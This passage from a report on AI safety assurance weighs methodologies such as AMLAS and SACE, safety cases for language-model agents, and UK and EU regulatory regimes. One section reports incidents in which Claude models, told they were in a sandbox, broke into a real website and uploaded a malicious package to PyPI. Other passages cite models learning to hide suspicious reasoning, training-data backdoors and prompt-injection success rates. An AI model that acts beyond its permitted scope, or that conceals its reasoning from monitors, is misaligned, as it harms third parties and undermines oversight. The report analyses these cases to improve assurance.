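- **highly dependable software:** 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1.5 × 0.85 = 1.34

The extra cost is recovered even if the calculation leaves out accidents. These ratios come from conventional software and may not hold for trained models, but the calculation shows why a product used for 15 years can justify more assurance than one replaced after 18 months.

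### When the benefit goes to someone else

Using the methodology on the braking system returns 600 more than it costs if everyone's losses count, but a developer that bears only a fifth of the harm loses 360. The other 960 of avoided harm benefits pedestrians who would otherwise be injured, their families, health services and others who have no say in the developer's budget.

A manager who rejects the full methodology here may have calculated correctly. Better estimates or cheaper training would not necessarily change the decision, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The developer breaks even when it bears half the harm, since 600 plus half of 1,200 equals the cost of 1,200. Liability law or insurers that charge more for weak evidence could raise its share towards that level. A regulator could also require the work. A public grant of just over 360 would also make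 the methodology worthwhile for the developer, and the total benefit to society would still exceed the cost.

The radiology start-up has the opposite problem. Its methodology is profitable mostly because it prevents a delay in 300 of sales. If the hospital would have bought an equally good tool from a competitor in the meantime, the delay would not harm patients, so the 300 would benefit only the start-up and the public return would still be −150. If no other tool exists, the delay also hurts patients, so an earlier sale has some public value. A buyer's demand can therefore make assurance profitable without making it worthwhile for society, so buyers should ask for evidence that they will use.

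*Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) lists other possible benefits of compliance: lower exposure to fines, better access to government contracts, easier recruitment, more loyal customers and greater appeal to investors. The claim about recruitment comes from the experience of the paper's working group. The paper also cites the consultancy Bain, which reported that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI doubled their profit impact from AI compared with others. This does not show that compliance caused the profit, because well-run companies may be better at both responsible AI and making a profit from AI. A developer should include such benefits in the calculation only if it can name the contract or the investor.

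### Using the same work for several products

Some of the cost of a full methodology occurs only once, because a company can reuse its staff training, procedures and templates for the next product. The commenter who gave the FDA the 560-hour figure said that experience had already reduced the time.

Splitting the invented costs into one-off and per-product parts changes two of the answers. Amounts are again in thousands of pounds.

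| Case | One-off cost | Cost for each product | Saving for each product | Products needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document-search tool | 200 | 60 | 45 | It never does |
| Radiology start-up, with no demand from a buyer | 240 | 160 | 250 | Three |
| Braking system, developer bears a fifth of the harm | 600 | 600 | 840 | Three |

With three radiology products, the start-up would spend 720 and save 750. This favours large companies, which can spread the one-off cost over many products. It may also explain why a method that seems reasonable to a carmaker looks absurd to a company with one app. Small companies could get some of the same benefit from shared templates, such as those Lee and colleagues propose for AI systems.

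How much a team can reuse depends on how similar the products are. In HSE's survey, one company complained about having to prepare separate safety cases for installations with identical designs. The complaint is fair for the parts that describe the design, but identical platforms can stand in different seas and have different crews. Similarly, two hospitals may use the same detector on different scanners, so the start-up can reuse its argument and test code but still needs new results.

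### Safety cases drafted by AI

Language models can already write a plausible safety case, which could reduce staff costs. The saving depends on how much of the draft a team can keep.

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (April 2026) compares assurance cases written by OpenAI's GPT-4o with cases written by people. It treats each case as a set of elements, such as claims and evidence, joined by links. On average, the model's drafts contained 75 to 90% of the elements in the human versions, but they reproduced the links much less accurately. In one group of cases, the drafts recovered 99% of the elements but only 17% of the links, and only about 20% of the links they contained were correct.

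This is a serious weakness, because the links are what a full methodology adds to a set of test results. A draft with the right claims but the wrong links could attach the fog test to a claim about braking distance, and a hurried reviewer might not notice. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are far more capable, so a company should test a current model on one of its own finished cases before deciding.

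AI can also look for flaws in an argument, much as Hawkins has developers do. A model can produce 50 objections in a minute, but an expert, whose time is expensive, still has to decide which ones matter. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses automating that judgement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores having language models review safety cases. That would cut costs further, but a model may miss the same flaws as the model that produced the work, so it is a poor replacement for an independent person.

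Młodawski and Wolniak propose a more cautious method for small companies. A language model drafts the documents that the AI Act requires and inserts a marker wherever it has low confidence. An expert resolves each marker, corrects the figures and approves the text, and the software blocks the product's release while any marker remains. They illustrate the method with an invented credit-scoring company, for which it produces a 17-page file, but they have not yet measured whether it saves time. The model may also leave errors unmarked, so the expert has to check the unmarked passages as well.

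Even good AI drafts would save only part of the cost. Suppose writing accounts for 120 of the radiology start-up's extra cost of 400, AI halves this, and checking the drafts adds back 20. The extra cost falls to 360, still well above the 250 it saves without a buyer's demand. The start-up would still have to collect the scans, pay specialists to label them and find someone independent to test the model. Offshore, preparing the safety cases took 14% of the money, so even free documents would have saved no more than that.

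## Whether the methodologies fit general-purpose models and agents

A developer may be unable to complete AMLAS, whatever its budget, because another company owns some of the artefacts. Most developers who build a product on a large language model are in this position, because they only pay for access to the model.

Agents raise further difficulties because the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a calendar or an email account. Suppose a clinic builds an agent that reads patients' messages, judges how urgent they are and books appointments. The worst hazard is that the agent books someone with chest pain into a routine appointment two weeks away. The figures below for this example are invented.

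### What a buyer can produce

AMLAS is not primarily meant for language models. Paterson and colleagues plan to extend it to reinforcement learning, unsupervised learning and some newer techniques, but they do not list language models. The clinic can still do much of the work AMLAS calls for.

| AMLAS stage | What the clinic can produce | What the supplier holds |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | A description of the service and the agent's share of its safety requirements | Nothing essential |
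| Safety requirements | Targets for judging urgency, and the conditions in which the agent must meet them | Nothing essential |
| Data management | Test messages that nurses have labelled | The training data and the record of how the supplier collected them |
| Model learning | A log of the clinic's own instructions, tools and settings | The model itself, the training log and the internal test results |
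| Verification | Results on messages the clinic has kept private | The access to the model's weights that a formal proof would need |
| Deployment | A log of assumptions, tests of the whole agent and a monitoring plan | The computers that run the model, and the timing of updates |

The first two stages need no access to the model. The clinic might require the agent to pass at least 99% of urgent messages to a nurse within five minutes. It could then list conditions that make this harder, such as misspellings, a relative writing on the patient's behalf, or a serious symptom mentioned at the end of a long message about something else.

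The middle of the argument lacks support because the clinic has almost no evidence that the training data were good enough or that the supplier developed the model adequately. Tests can't fully make up for this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave in response to specific prompts. The clinic's test messages would be very unlikely to include such a prompt.

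A more open supplier would solve only part of the problem. In AMLAS, the hazards determine the safety requirements, which determine what data to collect. The supplier, however, trained its model before anyone at the clinic had listed a hazard. Lee and colleagues point out that developers of such models discover the models' capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Even if a contract required it, the supplier could not show that it had chosen the data to cover patients who play down their symptoms, because nobody had selected data for that purpose.

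The clinic can mark the two unsupported claims as undeveloped and make the system depend on them less. Ordinary software could send every message that mentions chest pain to a nurse, whatever the model decides. The calendar's permissions could let the agent book appointments but not cancel them. The methodology has been used in part before. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* describes how a team applied three of the stages to assure an existing component of Quanser's vehicle.

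### Extensions for agents and general-purpose models

The actions of a reinforcement-learning or language-model agent affect what it encounters next, so a fixed set of labelled examples cannot represent its work. AMLAS-RL, York's version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning, therefore replaces the three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification.

York's researchers illustrate this with a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The verification team ran 500 trials with everything in random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

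| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal before energy runs out in at least 60% of trials | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of trials | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle missed two requirements in the harder trials, and the researchers advise returning to the data stage. The random trials are also weaker evidence than they appear. A score of 60.8% in 500 trials has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The second requirement limits the time on every trip, but the researchers report only averages. With an average of 15.5 steps, many trips could still have taken more than 20.

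The clinic could borrow the idea of a verification plan. Its testers would write scenarios in which a patient changes their story, the calendar is full or a booking fails halfway, then check the whole sequence of actions. Teams using AMLAS-RL also log sequences of behaviour, which helps them notice when a system has earned its reward in an undesirable way. But the method assumes that the team trains the model, so it does not provide the evidence the clinic lacks from its supplier.

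*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses general-purpose models directly. BIG stands for balanced (considering safety alongside issues such as privacy and fairness), integrated (connecting the technical and social sides) and grounded (keeping established habits such as attention to context). The argument covers the whole system, which suits the clinic because the harm depends on nurses and appointment times as well as on the model. It still needs evidence about the model.

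Part of the BIG Argument adapts *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024). Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen possible arguments on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three. One of the best was "externalized reasoning", which relies on reading the steps a model writes down before it answers. Bengio and colleagues have since warned that if developers train a model using feedback on those steps, it may learn to hide suspicious ones. A buyer may not know whether its supplier has trained a model this way.

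Lee and colleagues published a more detailed method in January 2026. They reviewed 112 studies, classified the claims, arguments and evidence in them, and proposed four patterns for problems typical of AI. One pattern is for hazards that teams discover only through testing. In its top claim, the team states a task, a context and a control. The clinic's claim might be "The agent is safe for booking appointments for adults who write in English, while it cannot cancel bookings." The clinic would support this claim by showing that the control works, explaining each failure it has found and fixed, and estimating the remaining risk.

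Another pattern, for tasks with no agreed standard of correctness, is to argue that the AI is no worse than what it replaces. This can take a lot of data. Suppose receptionists miss 2% of urgent messages, and the clinic wants to show that the agent's rate is at most one percentage point higher. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a worse agent and an 80% chance of accepting an equal one), the clinic would need about 2,400 urgent messages for the agent and another 2,400 for the receptionists. Having both judge the same messages could reduce the number. The clinic would also have to ask whether the receptionists were safe enough to begin with.

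### Safety cases at the companies that build the models

In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 12 companies had frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Several leading developers referred to safety cases in these frameworks, for example to justify their safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability level. But the update described the adoption of safety cases as limited and their suitability for general-purpose AI as contested.

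It also described weaknesses in the evidence. The OECD studied 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risks. Most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few published their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls worked in practice. Other researchers found that even leading firms often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. Without one, a safety case can stay unchanged after an incident that contradicts it.

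Some developers may argue that a model is safe because they followed their own framework. Lee and colleagues classify this as a guideline-based argument. It works only if following the framework keeps risk acceptable. The most important step is therefore deciding what risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks do not yet have clear methods for this.

Since that update, researchers have disagreed about what is wrong with these safety cases. Lee and colleagues think the traditional logic is not enough by itself, because the models keep changing and developers keep discovering new behaviour. Feakins and colleagues, writing in March 2026, think AI developers have adopted the name but left out much of the method. They criticise the focus on release, and also one template that uses test results to support the claim that a model poses no new cyber risk without arguing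 why those results are enough.

The two criticisms are compatible but lead to different work. Feakins and colleagues would have a developer consider hazards before training, and perhaps change the training data to limit knowledge useful for chemical or biological weapons. A buyer such as the clinic cannot do this, so Lee and colleagues' advice on keeping an argument current while the model changes is more useful to it.

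### When the supplier changes the model

Aircraft software stays fixed after certification until someone approves a change, whereas the clinic's supplier may replace the model without notice.

Under AMLAS, a team repeats the deployment stage for every update. When the update is a new language model, the clinic has to return to earlier stages, because the model has not passed the clinic's verification and may have abilities that create new hazards. For example, an agent that used to stop when the calendar rejected a booking might now find another way to make it.

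| Change | What the clinic can probably keep | What it should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Safety requirements, labelled messages and limits on the tools | A review of the hazards, all tests of the model's judgement, attacks on it, and tests of the whole agent |
| The clinic rewrites the agent's instructions | The hazard list and labelled messages | The same tests, because instructions can strongly affect behaviour |
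| The clinic adds a tool, such as access to prescriptions | Labelled messages for booking | The hazard workshop, then tests of everything the agent can do with the tool |
| The clinic trains the model further on its own messages | The hazard list and safety requirements | All the tests, including some on subjects unrelated to booking |

The last row is justified because a team that trains a model further for one task cannot assume that its other behaviour is unchanged. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which developers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

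Lee and colleagues give an example of an easier argument, in which a developer infers that a new model is safe because two earlier versions have been in safe use for more than a year and the new one does at least as well on their safety benchmarks. The clinic has reason to be wary of this inference, because benchmarks measure faults that people anticipated in the old model, and a more capable replacement may have others. The inference is more convincing if the clinic's own tests support it and the agent's permissions have not changed.

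Repeating tests takes less work than creating them, but it can still take many hours. A computer can compare the agent's urgency ratings with the nurses' labels in minutes. If a nurse also has to read 300 of the agent's replies at two minutes each, every update takes ten hours of a nurse's time, or 120 hours a year with monthly updates.

The clinic should therefore ask the supplier for a fixed version of the model and for notice before the supplier withdraws it. The clinic can then test the replacement while the old version is still in use. Running the same set of test messages every day may also reveal unannounced changes.

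Another option is to connect claims to live measurements, which Lee and colleagues take from work on "dynamic" safety cases. For example, the clinic could record how often nurses upgrade a message that the agent called routine. If the rate passed a limit, the software would mark the claim about urgency as unsupported and send all messages to nurses until someone investigated. Nurses would have to check a random sample of routine messages, because otherwise the clinic would not learn about urgent messages that the agent had called routine.

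### A simulation that was connected to the internet

A team also has to check that its assumptions about the operating context are correct. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find a secret piece of information by breaking into another machine on a network. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, according to The Decoder.

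In one test, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. When the model could not reach the fictional target, it found the real site and broke into it (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). In another test, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers download Python software.

Anthropic at first put most of the blame on the test setup. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company revised this explanation in September, when it also disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic now judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. It also had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of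 internet access, and found no further cases as serious.

The test setup relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the internet. Lee and colleagues use nearly the same assumption to illustrate deductive reasoning: if a system has no external network access, it cannot leak sensitive data over the network. The inference is valid, but a configuration error can make the premise false while the written argument stays the same. A safety case should therefore cite a check of the actual network as evidence, and the team should repeat that check whenever it rebuilds the environment.

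The clinic could make the same kind of mistake by connecting a test copy of its agent to the real calendar. Before each round of tests, someone should check that the test environment cannot reach an outside website and that a trial booking made there does not appear in the real calendar. The test copy should also have its own passwords, which do not work on the real system.

Either approach to assurance might have failed to prevent these break-ins. A team using AMLAS could have recorded "no internet access" in its log of assumptions and accepted a partner's word for it. A team using targeted techniques could have checked the wrong machine. The incidents also show that testing can itself cause harm. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests, so a red-teaming exercise on a capable agent needs its own hazard analysis.

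Checking the network would also not have been enough in every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions. A team therefore needs separate evidence about what an agent can reach and what it does with that access.

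### Adapt the structure, or test and monitor for now

Lee and colleagues, like Feakins and colleagues, want to adapt safety cases to general-purpose models. The alternative is to rely on testing and monitoring until the methods mature. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They also report an objection from Bowen and colleagues, who argue that once a developer has one compelling safety case, "testing can stop".

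Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence throughout a system's life. As a description of good practice, this answers Bowen and colleagues. It answers Greenblatt less well, because a developer under pressure to release a model is still prone to confirmation bias.

Testing and monitoring have serious limits too. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025. If each try had the same independent chance of success, about 7%, an attacker with 30 tries would succeed almost 90% of the time, and anyone can send the clinic 30 messages. Limiting what the agent can do may therefore protect patients more than another round of tests.

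How well a safety case fits depends largely on how narrow its top claim is. The clinic can list the ways booking an appointment might hurt someone, so a short argument with its gaps marked is worth writing now. The supplier cannot list all the uses of its model, so it would find it much harder to argue that the model is safe for every customer. It has to rely more on tests, monitoring and limits on access, and should make narrower claims.

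Neither approach currently gives the clinic enough evidence to let the model alone decide who needs urgent care. Until one does, a nurse should read every message before the agent books a routine appointment. The clinic should count the nurse's time when deciding whether the agent is worth having.

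## When regulators and customers decide the matter

A company that sells an appointment-booking agent to NHS clinics in England has to write a clinical safety case, even if it calculates that a few tests would be the better choice. Some regulators and customers require a safety case, while others require particular evidence, such as a hazard analysis or a description of the training data, but no overall argument. Voluntary standards and guidance become binding only when a customer writes them into a contract.

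| Regime | What it calls for | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| English health care: DCB0129 | A safety case | Manufacturers of health IT |
| UK nuclear sites | A safety case | The operator of the site |
| UK defence: JSP 936 | Particular evidence, plus a place in the wider safety case if the AI affects safety | Ministry of Defence staff, who pass demands on to suppliers |
| EU AI Act | Particular evidence | Mainly providers of high-risk systems |
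| Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument and the evidence for it | Nobody, unless a contract says so |
| Defence AI Centre's handbook | Model cards, system cards and a recommended process | Nobody, unless a contract says so |

### Health care in England

DCB0129 is the NHS's clinical safety standard for companies that make health IT. The manufacturer must appoint a registered clinician trained in clinical risk as its clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, and write a clinical safety case report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. A companion standard, DCB0160, gives similar duties to the hospital or clinic that uses the product. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

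DCB0129 covers health software in general and does not specify how to test a trained model. The maker of the booking agent could therefore hold a hazard workshop, test the agent on different groups of patients and cite the results in its report. Selected techniques can satisfy the standard if somebody connects them in an argument. However, a report could follow the required structure and still contain almost nothing about the training data.

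AMLAS would fill that gap, and its supplement helps manufacturers use it alongside DCB0129. The supplement is guidance, so a manufacturer can comply with DCB0129 without it. AMLAS and DCB0129 fit together well because the hazard log supplies the system-level hazards that AMLAS needs as an input, and the AMLAS artefacts become evidence in the clinical safety case. But AMLAS alone would not be enough, because it does not cover faults such as a database losing appointments, or provide for a clinical safety officer. SACE is useful mainly for products that act on their own, and less useful for a tool that only advises a doctor. Neither methodology replaces medical-device approval, which many products that diagnose or guide treatment also need.

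### Nuclear sites

British nuclear law mostly sets goals, so an operator must show that it has reduced risks as low as is reasonably practicable but can choose how. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project in which regulators and operators worked through mock assurance cases for two uses of machine learning. One system would judge how runny radioactive sludge is, so that staff know how far to fill a storage container. The other would look for defects in radiographs of welds.

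The weld system either clears each radiograph or flags it as showing unacceptable defects. A radiographer then reviews every flagged radiograph but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of the defects that need action, demonstrated with 95% confidence. A system meets this target if it finds 29 out of 29 independent defects, or 45 out of 46, by the same reasoning as for the warehouse robot's failure-free encounters.

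Good manufacturing makes defects rare, so even 46 suitable examples may be hard to collect. ONR advises considering early on whether synthetic images or images from other applications would be appropriate. The developers also trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so their tests cannot show how often the system would raise a false alarm on a sound weld. At the data stage, a team using AMLAS would have had to justify leaving out normal images.

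A 90% target also allows the system to miss one serious defect in ten, and the radiographer would see only some of those. The operator's safety case therefore cannot rely on the test result alone and has to explain what else would prevent or contain a leak.

ONR found no fundamental reason why either system would be incompatible with existing regulation, though this is not a formal regulatory position. The project looked at AMLAS, but ONR expects that each application will probably need its own evidence framework for now, in proportion to the AI's role. An operator could therefore use AMLAS for the component, or SACE for a robot that sorts waste, but neither would guarantee approval. Both omit some legal requirements, including a comparison with other ways of doing the job over the whole life of the plant. ONR also wants operators to consider whether staff will lose the skills they need when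 the AI is unavailable.

The safety consultancy Adelard concludes in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, that an AI component cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software. The operator should instead make the case for the whole system, including the people who supervise it. The AI may still be justified if it removes more risk than it adds, for example if a robot keeps workers away from radiation. This approach is closer to SACE than to AMLAS because it starts with the system.

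Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) suggests how a regulator could grade these systems by risk. The risk rises with the AI's autonomy, the effect of its failures on safety functions, and the difficulty of detecting those failures. For example, a failure with a minor effect on safety is low risk if a monitor would notice it, and medium risk if the output is wrong but plausible. The grading leaves out how often failures happen because Adelard considers that too hard to estimate for many AI systems. Adelard also judges that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessment, so an operator should not expect a certificate to settle the matter.

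### UK defence

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is a directive to the ministry's own staff. It separates what they "must" do from what they "should" do. Many of the compulsory items are evidence that a team could produce in more than one way.

| What JSP 936 requires | Selected technique that could provide it | Where a full methodology provides it |
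|---|---|---|
| An analysis of the hazards that the AI introduces | Hazard workshop | SACE (AMLAS needs the system's hazards as an input) |
| Separate training, test and verification data | None, unless the team sets data aside before training | AMLAS data stage |
| Tests across the operating context, including its limits and realistic rare cases | Subgroup and robustness tests | AMLAS verification |
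| Safe behaviour outside the operating context | Runtime monitor and fallback, with tests of both | SACE's seventh stage |
| Tests of old and new behaviour after an update | Regression tests | AMLAS deployment stage |
| A record of where all the training and test data came from | A data card, if the supplier knows the answer | AMLAS data stage |

A careful team could meet most of these requirements with selected techniques, but it would have to plan them before training the model. If the AI affects safety, the ministry also requires the wider safety case to include the AI's risks, so test reports alone would not be enough.

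AMLAS fits JSP 936 especially well. Both call for data that is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and the ministry takes these four properties from a 2021 paper co-written by Colin Paterson, one of AMLAS's developers. The ministry still declines to prescribe how teams should handle the differences between AI and ordinary software. However, AMLAS and SACE do not meet all of JSP 936's requirements, which include legal advice, an assessment of ethical risks, an analysis of how an adversary might interfere with the AI, and suitable staff training.

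The requirement to record where the data came from is a serious problem for anyone building on a language model. JSP 936 covers language models used in human-resources applications, for example, but a supplier that rents its model cannot document the training data. The ministry lets teams tailor even "must" requirements when compliance is impossible, provided that they assess and manage the added risk. In the cover note, it describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to plan a route to compliance.

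These demands reach suppliers through contracts, which do not yet fully reflect them. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the duty to monitor AI after delivery has not yet been translated into specific contract terms. The ministry's standard terms on intellectual property cover patents and technical documents but were not designed for training data or model weights. A supplier should therefore ask which parts of JSP 936 its contract will include and who will own the evidence.

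Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the JSP 936 directive in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and judging whether it is adequate. According to *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, PulseAugur's summary of their report, the directive is a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

The Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook* (2026) provides some of that guidance. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's templates for model cards and system cards. The handbook also has a process map, which sets out the recommended activities, the evidence each one needs, and whom to consult when a problem goes beyond the development team. Its section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote the article.

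The cards suit a team that uses selected techniques, because each result has an obvious place and a reviewer can compare suppliers under the same headings. An AMLAS team could fill in much of both cards from artefacts it already has. But a completed card is not a safety argument. A supplier could complete the card for a warehouse robot by reporting that it detects 97% of people and listing dim light as a limitation, without explaining why the robot is safe on the night shift.

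### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 is a voluntary specification, but a detector supplier may have little choice if a carmaker asks for it. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a worked example for a road-sign detector with essentially the same three safety requirements as the stop-sign project described earlier.

The specification asks the team to define the detector's inputs. In Hawkins's example, this means describing both the road conditions and the images themselves, including their size and resolution. The software can then reject an image that is too dark or noisy, and the car can switch to a safe state. The team must also:

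- trace each safety requirement to its source
- justify the type of AI it has chosen
- assess how the car's computer differs from the one used in development
- tell the engineers responsible for the rest of the system about any conditions in which the detector does not meet its requirements

Selected techniques would satisfy ISO/PAS 8800 only if the team connected them in an assurance argument. AMLAS would cover most of the work on the component, which is unsurprising because Hawkins helped develop it. But the example does not address every requirement in the specification and leaves hardware faults to ISO 26262, so an AMLAS team would have to add that work. SACE could supply requirements for the whole car, though carmakers already have ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for much of this.

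Even this example contains a badly worded requirement. Where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this would allow false detections in 99% of frames. The intended limit is 1%, and a supplier should correct the wording before it goes into a contract.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates two groups of high-risk systems: those for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for products to 2 August 2028. The Act excludes purely military systems and leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own approval laws, so few of its duties would apply directly to the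 stop-sign detector.

Article 11 and Annex IV set out the technical documentation that a provider must prepare before selling a high-risk system:

- its purpose, versions, hardware and instructions for use
- its design and development, including any models or tools from other companies
- the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of its data
- arrangements for human oversight
- test methods and results, with signed and dated reports, and cybersecurity measures
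- its limitations, its accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable risks
- the risk management system
- changes during the system's life
- the standards applied, or the other solutions used to meet the requirements
- the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring the system after sale

The provider must keep this file for ten years after the AI system goes on the market. The provider must also have a quality management system, and the AI system must log events automatically.

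Small firms can use a simplified form for the technical documentation and scale their quality management system to their size. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, lower fees for conformity assessment and lower maximum fines. These concessions reduce paperwork more than they reduce the underlying work, because a four-person company still has to manage risks, check its data and test its system.

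Selected techniques could provide much of the required evidence, since the Act does not require a safety case, but the team would need to choose techniques that cover the whole list, not just the worst hazard. AMLAS would cover most of the entries on data and testing, and SACE would help with foreseeable risks and the design of human oversight. Both focus on safety, so they are less useful for a recruitment tool, whose main danger is discrimination. Neither provides the quality management system or the declaration of conformity.

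For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so a product could go on sale with a complete file that no outsider has read.

### Barriers for small suppliers

Besides producing the evidence a buyer demands, suppliers entering defence and national-security work may need security clearance and secure computers, and may have to wait a long time for a contract. CSIS reports that the Ministry of Defence's ten largest suppliers account for 39% of its procurement budget, although much of the country's AI talent works in smaller firms.

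*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute, draws on 15 interviews with people from government and industry. It reports large differences between organisations. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early and do most of their assurance themselves, while several interviewees called outside help critical for defence, which lacks the staff to do it all. Police forces cannot describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they tend to return to the same few companies that are already vetted.

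Buyers want assurance because mistakes can have severe consequences, policy requires it, and they need to check suppliers' claims. Karner and colleagues found that confusion about the services on offer, lack of money and slow procurement hold demand back. Skills shortages and unclear regulatory guidance limit supply. They conducted too few interviews to show which of these obstacles matters most.

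One interviewee wanted the government to set criteria and thresholds, have outside firms test systems against them, and then validate the results. This would help small suppliers in particular, because they would know how much evidence is enough before spending money on it. Karner and colleagues report that some organisations have not worked out their own levels of risk, so they do not know how much assurance to ask for.

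The ministry has tried to open the market. In April 2026 it introduced a three-month route for buying software and AI, whereas contracts above £20 million had previously taken six and a half years on average. Small and medium-sized British firms make up half of the suppliers on a £900 million framework for decision-support tools. These changes make it easier to compete, but a start-up still has to pay for its own assurance evidence.

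### Common requirements or a lighter touch

Common requirements help buyers, who can compare products only if suppliers report the same things. They also protect people who have no say in the purchase, such as a pedestrian in front of someone else's car. A small firm can prepare one set of evidence for ten customers instead of answering ten different questionnaires. Without a requirement, outside review may not happen. One expert in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it, partly because internal teams often know the system and the business better than outsiders do. Others thought a process designed for a particular field would make companies more willing.

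Heavy requirements favour large firms because much of the cost is fixed. A £200,000 compliance file costs 2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of £10 million, but 0.02% for one with £1 billion. If several start-ups leave the market, the safest product may be among those lost. Heavy requirements can also reward paperwork, because an assessor can count completed headings much faster than they can judge whether a test set represents, for example, night-shift conditions.

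Current rules impose some of the burdens of standardisation without all the benefits. There are many documents to read. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, analysed 37 from the UK and EU, 30 of them in versions from 2024 or later. But even a detailed document can leave the measures unspecified. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence asks for meaningful measures of acceptable performance but provides no common scale of dependability. Two suppliers can therefore both report 97% accuracy when one has counted people and the other has counted video frames. A shared definition and a shared test would make those figures comparable.

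Fixed thresholds can become outdated as the technology improves. ONR argues that goal-setting regulation accommodates AI better than detailed rules, which often need time to mature. ONR is judging its own system, but the weld project supports its argument to some extent, since the operators could adopt an existing inspection target without waiting for a new AI standard.

The best compromise is probably to standardise what suppliers report and let them choose their methods. Every supplier of a detector could state its operating context, the number of independent test cases, how it chose them, and every type of failure it found. The buyer would set the pass mark according to the harm a failure could cause. A team using selected techniques could meet this requirement for a low-risk product, while the buyer of a dangerous one could also demand a full assurance argument.

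Public test facilities would reduce the cost further. The Ministry of Defence's AI Model Arena already lets suppliers demonstrate their models on the same realistic defence tasks, so a start-up doesn't have to build its own test site and the buyer gets comparable results. CSIS wants the ministry to make the arena permanent and connect its results to monitoring after delivery. The buyer would still need separate evidence about the finished system, because a model that does well in the arena may perform differently once it is in a vehicle.
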